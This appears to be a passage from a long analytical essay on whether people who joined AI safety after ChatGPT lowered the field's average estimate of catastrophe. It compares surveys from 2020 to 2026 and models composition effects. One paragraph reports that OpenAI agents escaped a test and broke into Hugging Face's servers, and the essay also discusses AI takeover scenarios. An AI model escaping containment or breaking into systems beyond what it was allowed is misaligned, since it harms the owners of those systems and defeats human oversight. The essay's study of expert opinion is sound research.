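Chance could explain some of the rest. If the true share were 80% and the 19 respondents were a random sample, 11 or fewer of them would give an estimate above 10% about 2% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the 19 weren't a random sample, since most of the people who received the survey didn't answer it.

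The 2020 survey contains a second sign that views were changing before ChatGPT. Clarke and colleagues found that, since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had come to think it less likely that a single AI system with hostile goals would quickly become able to take over the world. This scenario was the classic worry of the early field, and many people knew it from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

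This is better evidence of a change than the failed forecast, because each person was comparing their present view with their own past one. But they were relying on memory, and the question covered only one route to catastrophe. Most of the other scenarios in the survey had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who joined the field in 2014 might have put the risk at 20%, all of it from a sudden takeover by one system. By 2020 they might still have said 20%, but divided it between that scenario, a gradual loss of control to many AI systems, and a war made worse by AI. They would be among the 69% even though their overall estimate hadn't changed. Clarke's team offer a similar explanation.

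### A survey with many recent arrivals

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. This is the most useful survey for studying newcomers because so many respondents were new. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. About a quarter had been involved for less than a year, so they must have started after ChatGPT's release. About 35% had started one to two years before the survey, a period that includes months on both sides of the release. Between about 25% and 60% of respondents therefore started after ChatGPT.

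Respondents seemed concerned about the risks of AI. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Even if everyone with two or more years in the field supported this, at least a third of the newer people must have supported it too for the total to reach 60%. Respondents also generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI.

Support for a pause doesn't necessarily indicate a high p(doom). A person who puts the risk at 5% might want a pause because 5% is too high when everyone's life is at stake, and someone who puts it at 40% might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to ignore it. The published results don't include a probability of catastrophe, so they can't be compared with the figures from 2020 and 2021.

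AE Studio has released the anonymised answers with its *alignment survey dashboard*, a tool for filtering and comparing them. The company's staff have used the data to compare the numbers of men and women at different levels of experience, so it should also be possible to compare views on a pause by level of experience. No such comparison appears to have been published.

One respondent tried something close to this with the public tool and found that about 55% of people who had published an alignment paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If people without a paper are mostly newer, newcomers supported a pause more than established researchers did, which is the opposite of what the claim about newcomers would suggest. But people who have published haven't necessarily been in the field longer. Someone could join from a university in 2023 and publish within months,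 while someone who runs a training programme for five years may never write a paper. Academics who moved into safety for the research are probably more common in the published group, so that group's lower support for a pause could even reflect the unworried newcomers the claim describes.

A bigger problem is that AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong. Civil servants and professors who had moved into safety but didn't read LessWrong would probably never have seen the invitation, and they seem most likely to have joined without much fear of extinction.

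The invitation was also very open. A reader of *Survey for alignment researchers!* asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher, and AE Studio encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part. The company gave $40 to a safety organisation of the respondent's choice for each eligible reply. One person wasn't sure they knew enough to be called an alignment researcher, but said they answered mainly because the list included AI Safety Camp, a training programme that needed money.

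Another reader gave up halfway through because the survey was long and some of the questions didn't interest them. They guessed that busy senior people would do the same, leaving a more junior sample. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research among their employers. Berg and colleagues also report that 18% of respondents led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. This is reasonable evidence that the sample wasn't full of hobbyists. A junior sample would be useful for learning about newcomers, but this survey reached only those who read LessWrong.

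The results agree with the answers of the few safety researchers in Field's survey, mostly recent fellows, who firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. Both samples were recruited through channels that favour people who already take these risks seriously.

### The 2026 summit

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, runs it. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

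The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, so about a quarter of respondents thought disaster was at least as likely as not. Nine people, or 15%, gave 70% or more. Nobody gave less than 5%, which was the median answer to similar questions in the surveys of machine learning authors.

The question covered every cause of disaster, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It is unclear how much this raised the answers, because the organisers didn't ask how much of each estimate came from AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and would most likely result from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another wrote about companies and countries racing to build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

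People also disagreed about disempowerment. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment as long as people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

The question may also leave out the risk on which attendees most favoured spending more, which is that a small group of people uses AI to seize permanent power. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for this, while opinion leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI itself taking over. A permanent dictatorship run by humans with obedient AI may not count as "human disempowerment", since some humans would still be in charge. An attendee whose worries had moved from rogue AI to dictators could therefore give a lower answer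 without believing that the overall danger had fallen.

Attendees may have leaned against spending more on AI takeover work without thinking takeover was unlikely. The organisers asked where additional money should go, and someone may think that a large problem already gets its fair share. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on this work.

### Who was invited

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected to how the organisers presented the results. He thought they had chosen guests partly because they shared the views of a cluster of people around effective altruism, Constellation (an AI safety research centre in Berkeley) and Trajan House (an office for related organisations in Oxford). He estimated that this cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Attendees also received essays by prominent members of the cluster, some of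 which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. Kulveit thought that polling these people and then announcing what leaders in the field believed amounted to an echo chamber.

The organiser who replied accepted that an event about existential risk would select for people who care about it, but thought Kulveit exaggerated the influence of the essays. The organisers had recommended some at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many people had probably thought about these questions long before, and the organiser believed that many had filled in the survey before reading the essays, but didn't have the full data to check.

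Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thought this reply missed Kulveit's point, because other groups care about existential risk too. He named five: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee answered that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

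Ngo was more concerned about the word "leaders". He would call only a few people in each group key thinkers, so averaging over such a large gathering mixes them with many others. He suggested checking whether each group's strongest critics of the prevailing view had been invited, and guessed that the summit would do neither very well nor very badly on this test.

These objections push the estimate in different directions. More guests from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the average, while more machine learning academics would probably have lowered it. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to go to a meeting about existential security. The lowest estimates in the wider field are therefore almost certainly missing.

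For premise 4, the focus on leaders matters even more than the choice of groups. It usually takes years to become the head of an organisation or known as a key thinker, so a leader in 2026 is more likely than a junior researcher to have joined before ChatGPT. The summit may therefore have left out most of the newcomers whose effect on the average is in dispute. If CEA used the same approach as in 2023, not all the attendees were researchers. In its announcement of that year's event, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, CEA described a mix of people who work directly on the problems and people who support such work.

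### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | Question | Who answered | Recruitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, including through war or misuse | 75 safety and governance researchers | Invitations to 135 people, mostly at named organisations | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | Future drastically worse because of (1) too little technical safety research or (2) AI not doing what its deployers intended | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | About 117 people, reached directly or through their employers | Medians 20% and 30%, means about 30% and 40% |
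| Berg and colleagues, early 2024 | Support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI | About 125 alignment researchers | Open call on LessWrong, with $40 to charity per eligible reply | Over 60% in favour |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 leaders and others in the field | Guests at an invitation-only event who agreed to publication | Median 25%, mean 34% |

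The surveys show no sign of a large fall in estimates. The 2026 median lies between Bensinger's two medians from 2021, and so does the mean. The median has more than doubled since the 2020 survey, from 10% to 25%. It would be unfair to cite that rise as evidence that the field has become more alarmed, or the drop from 30% to 25% as evidence that it has calmed down.

The 2020 question is probably the better match for the one from 2026, because both were about existential disaster in fairly plain terms. The 2026 deadline of 2100 also falls between the two periods that Clarke's team asked about in 2020, the next 50 years and any time. If respondents in 2020 had been given that deadline, their median would presumably have been between 5% and 10%. The risk from causes other than AI would then have to be very large to account for the whole rise to 25%. But the answer options in 2020 may have pulled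 people towards low numbers, and the respondents at the summit were a different group.

Bensinger's 2021 questions are a worse match for the 2026 survey. Even if humans survive and stay in control, the future could be drastically less valuable than it might have been, for instance if AI systems pursue the wrong targets and people never notice what they have lost. That would count in 2021 but probably not in 2026. A nuclear war that killed everyone without AI being involved would count only in 2026. The first difference would make the 2021 estimates higher relative to those from 2026, the second would make them lower, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

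Less worried newcomers could have lowered the core field's average even if early members' estimates have stayed at about 25%, and a survey of leaders would show almost none of that change. AE Studio surveyed many newcomers but published no risk estimates, and the summit organisers, who did publish them, probably surveyed few newcomers. So the surveys of the core field don't support premise 4, but they don't fit the question well enough to refute it either.

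### The surveys that could have helped

A survey from October and November 2022, the last weeks before ChatGPT, nearly provided a much better baseline. A team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed people who knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (Aird and Räuker, 2023) reports that the team wrote to 229 people and got 107 replies, more than in any of the other surveys that asked safety researchers for a probability. Among other questions, the team asked how high the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was.

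Their public announcement gives no figures. The results are in a shared folder with rules about passing them on. The folder was at first open only on request, but Aird later opened it to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed. He kept the rules about passing the results on. If someone asked a similar group the same question today, the two sets of answers would fall much closer to the start and end of the period after ChatGPT than the surveys in the table do.

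The summit could also have provided estimates to compare over time, since CEA held one in 2023 too, but no published survey of attendees' risk estimates from that year has turned up. The organisers of Alignment Jams, short research events that attract many beginners, have mentioned surveying participants' attitudes before and after the events and running a separate survey that asked for p(doom). They offered to share results privately with anyone interested.

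The surveys don't break down risk estimates by year of entry into the field, though this would take only one more question, about when the respondent started working on AI safety. Clarke and colleagues came close in 2020 by asking people to compare their current views with those from their first year in the field, but their public summary doesn't separate long-standing members from recent ones.

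## New people or changed minds

The mean answers to Bensinger's two questions in 2021 were about 30% and 40%, and the summit's mean in 2026 was 34%. Even if those numbers were comparable, a flat average wouldn't show that newcomers had no effect, because existing members could have become more worried as less worried newcomers joined. A fall in the average wouldn't prove that newcomers caused it, either.

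A formula helps to separate the effect of new people from that of changed minds. Call everyone who joined before the end of 2022 a veteran, and let w be the newcomers' share of the field. Then

field mean = (1 − w) × veterans' mean + w × newcomers' mean

Newcomers can produce a composition effect only if w rises. Within-person change, in which people revise their own estimates, can move the field mean even if w stays the same.

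In the table below, the 64% comes from McAleese's counts, and the veterans' starting figure of 35% is halfway between Bensinger's two means. Nobody has measured either group's mean in 2026, so all the estimates are illustrative.

| Case | Newcomers' share | Veterans' mean | Newcomers' mean | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers | 0% | 35% | – | 35% |
| Unworried newcomers | 64% | 35% | 15% | 22% |
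| Newcomers much like veterans | 64% | 35% | 33% | 34% |
| Veterans more worried than before | 64% | 50% | 25% | 34% |
| Everyone calmer than before | 64% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Survey that reaches few newcomers | 20% | 35% | 15% | 31% |

Unworried newcomers lower the mean by 13 points in the second row. Fewer newcomers would lower it less. If they held half the posts, the mean would be 25%.

Two of the rows end at 34%, the summit's figure, but newcomers' estimates are close to veterans' in one and half as high in the other. Suppose that in the second field the newcomers arrived at 15% and have since risen to 25%, while the veterans rose from 35% to 50%. Recruitment lowered the mean by 13 points, and changes of mind raised it by 12. Someone who saw only the two averages, 35% and 34%, would miss both changes.

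A fall is just as ambiguous. The mean could drop to 22% because unworried people joined, or because everyone became less worried and the newcomers were no different from anyone else.

### How large a change the surveys could detect

Even if the surveys had asked identical questions, they would have been too small to detect a shift of several points. The summit's 59 answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24 points, which gives a standard error of about 3 points (24 divided by the square root of 59). So if the organisers had picked 59 people at random from the field, their mean would typically have missed the field's true mean by about 3 points, and occasionally by 6 or more.

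Bensinger had 44 respondents and reported no standard deviation. If their answers were as spread out as those in the summit survey, each of his means would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the difference between the two surveys would have a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.6²), or about 4.8 points. By convention, a difference must be about twice its standard error, here about 9 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

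Suppose unworried newcomers made up 64% of the respondents in 2026 and lowered the field's mean from 35% to 22%. A drop that large would have passed that test about three times in four. If the same newcomers had made up only 20% of respondents, the expected drop would have been 4 points, and the test would have missed it about seven times in eight. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop would require about 560 respondents in each survey, more than the 400 people McAleese counted in the whole core field in 2022.

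These calculations also assume random samples, which neither survey had. The choice of whom to invite adds an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

### Researchers who revised their estimates

Paul Christiano is the clearest dated example of someone changing their estimate. He is a veteran of the field who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Ten weeks later, in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that an AI takeover in the next year looked "more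 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

This comparison is better than any between surveys because the period was the same each time and the event was much the same. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano cited as reasons the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and new findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

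The change may still be smaller than it looks. In ratio terms, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so Christiano could have used his November phrase in September. But he added that the risk would be well above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down, so he seems to have become more worried.

But his estimate of the chance that a takeover will ever happen, which was 22% in 2023, may not have changed. Someone who comes to expect powerful AI sooner can move most of that 22% into the next three years without changing the total.

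Most of the other public revisions that autumn were explicitly about timing. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he was shortening his timelines again and that enormous changes might come within months rather than years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) described many people, including the AI Futures Project, re-evaluating their forecasts after METR's report, though he also found plenty of sceptics.

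Shorter timelines probably raise p(doom) somewhat, because they leave less time to solve alignment. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines explained about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

These examples are a poor guide to which way veterans as a group have moved, because a board member who doubles his estimate is more likely to make the news than a researcher who quietly goes from 30% to 10%. In essays written for the February summit, some attendees saw grounds for optimism, arguing that alignment might be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought the current models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones.

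Since then, events may have changed many minds at once. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Martin (2026) explained in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that by September, incidents and warnings from researchers had made self-improving AI a central public issue. In October, Pariser (2026) attended a Berkeley conference of AI researchers, executives and safety activists and sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath the friendly surface, as he recounted in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*. That is one visitor's impression of a few hundred people, but nobody seems to have described the February summit in similar terms.

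Every survey of the core field found so far predates that autumn's AI advances and shortened forecasts, so the summit's 34% may already be out of date. If everyone's estimate has jumped, the next survey will show a rise whether or not newcomers are less worried than veterans. Some readers will take that rise as proof that newcomers are at least as worried.

The population that newcomers come from may also have changed its views. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. As with AE Studio's respondents, we can't infer their p(doom) from their support for a slowdown. But if machine learning researchers in general have become more worried, people who join the safety field in 2027 may start from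 higher estimates than those who joined in 2023. Treating everyone who arrived after ChatGPT as one cohort would hide that difference.

### Learning and leaving

Some people join the field before deciding how worried to be. In autumn 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explained that he was less concerned than the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, and had agreed partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had mostly worried about climate change, and decided that joining the advisory panel was the moment to think through the risk from AI.

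A survey taken the week Gowers joined would have recorded his estimate before he had done that thinking. Suppose many newcomers are like him, and they enter with an estimate of 15%, as in the second row of the table, and reach 30% after two years of work on the subject. If veterans stayed at 35%, the field's mean would fall from 35% to 22% and then rise to 32%. Surveys in 2021 and 2026 could easily miss the dip.

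Learning could also lower estimates of catastrophe. People who are frightened when they join the field may calm down once they see how many of the problems are ordinary engineering.

Departures can also change the average. The ten-person field from the first section had estimates from 5% to 90% and a mean of 43%. If the two people at 90% give up and leave, the mean falls to 31%, even though nobody has joined or changed their mind. This is also a composition effect, but newcomers don't cause it. To separate the effect of departures from that of newcomers, someone would have to track people who left the field, and all the surveys so far cover only those who stayed.

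Survey results can also shift when people change jobs. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He therefore hadn't been in the core safety field. His departure would remove a very worried respondent from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the safety field would gain one if he took a job in it.

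At least one of his colleagues was alarmed and stayed. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at the company publicly gave that estimate after the resignation. So departures don't necessarily leave only the less worried people behind.

### The wording of the question

A difference in wording can also look like a change of mind, as it can with Christiano's estimates. In spring 2023 he said on the Bankless podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level (Fortune, 2023). Within days he published the 22% for an AI takeover and the 46% for the broader kind of failure. Anyone who compared only the 50% with the 22% would have recorded a sharp drop in his p(doom).

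Two figures linked to Paul Christiano's November 2026 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel also can't be compared with his 22%. The 10% was his estimate for a single year, with some allowance for developers slowing down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised his message as a 50% chance of disaster if the industry presses ahead as fast as it can.

Apart from the effects of wording, individual answers are unsteady. Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. One respondent to Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* gave ranges instead of single numbers, 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton calls all such estimates wild guesses.

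This unsteadiness affects averages less than one might expect. If one person answers 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, the errors cancel, and the standard error accounts for what remains. But a change of wording or alarming news in the week of the survey pushes most people in the same direction, so those effects don't cancel.

### Pressure on employees

People who work for AI companies may say less than they believe. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three had published a letter saying they feared that communications about their dismissal had chilled open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).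 The company also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, ABC News reported. The dispute is evidence that safety researchers allege pressure not to disagree openly, but not that anyone changed a survey answer because of it.

Coxon made a related allegation when he resigned. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private.

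People made similar complaints long before the present boom. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk at 1–10% in 2017, when the commenter believed most specialists put it above 10%. The commenter thought cautious writers publish the lowest number they can defend, and readers then anchor on it. But the claim about specialists was based on private correspondence, and Bensinger's survey didn't fully support it.

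There is also evidence against strong pressure to keep quiet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a public statement that AI development might accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. People who are afraid to mention the risk at all don't usually sign such statements. However, signing alongside more than a thousand colleagues is safer than telling a reporter that your employer has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and the statement came before the October dismissals.

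Pressure to report lower estimates could explain a fall in the average only if it grew between the two surveys. If it lowered everyone's answers by the same amount in 2021 and 2026, any real change would still show. Such pressure would also affect few people, because safety staff at the three leading companies make up only about a tenth of the core field. If each of them reported a figure 10 points below their real one, the field's mean would drop by only 1 point.

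Anonymity should reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Summit attendees could keep their answers out of the published results, and someone who worried about an employer's reaction may have done so. In other parts of the field, people may instead feel pressure not to give low estimates. An employee of an organisation that exists to prevent extinction might hesitate to tell a colleague that the chance is 2%.

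### The four questions a survey would need

To separate the effect of new people from the effect of changed minds, a survey would need at least four facts about each respondent: the year they began AI safety work, why they joined, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe when they joined, and their estimate now.

The year of entry gives w, at least among respondents, and splits the current answers into the two means in the formula. This alone would be a big improvement, because comparing two groups who answer the same question in the same week is much easier than comparing surveys five years apart. If veterans average 35% and newcomers 15%, and the answers are as spread out as the summit's, a random sample of 25 people from each group, which is fewer people than answered the summit survey, would have a better than 80% chance of revealing the gap.

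People's estimates when they entered the field would help show whether it attracted people who were already worried or whether they became worried after joining. If newcomers average 30% now, they may have arrived at 30%, or they may have arrived at 15% and raised their estimates later. Only the second case would support the claim that entry has become less selective. Veterans' estimates at entry would show how selective the older field was.

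People's memories of their old estimates aren't reliable, especially after a year as alarming as 2026. A better method is to ask newcomers for their estimates when they start, then ask the same people again later in the same words. Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA could easily add the question to the surveys they already give participants. Asking after admission would be better, because applicants will guess which answer the selectors want. Repeating the question to the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a guess, asking 50 people twice would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 4 points.

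Asking people why they joined tests the part of the claim about motives, and the form should allow more than one answer. According to Gowers, Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, both because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. A form that allowed only one answer would leave out one of these reasons.
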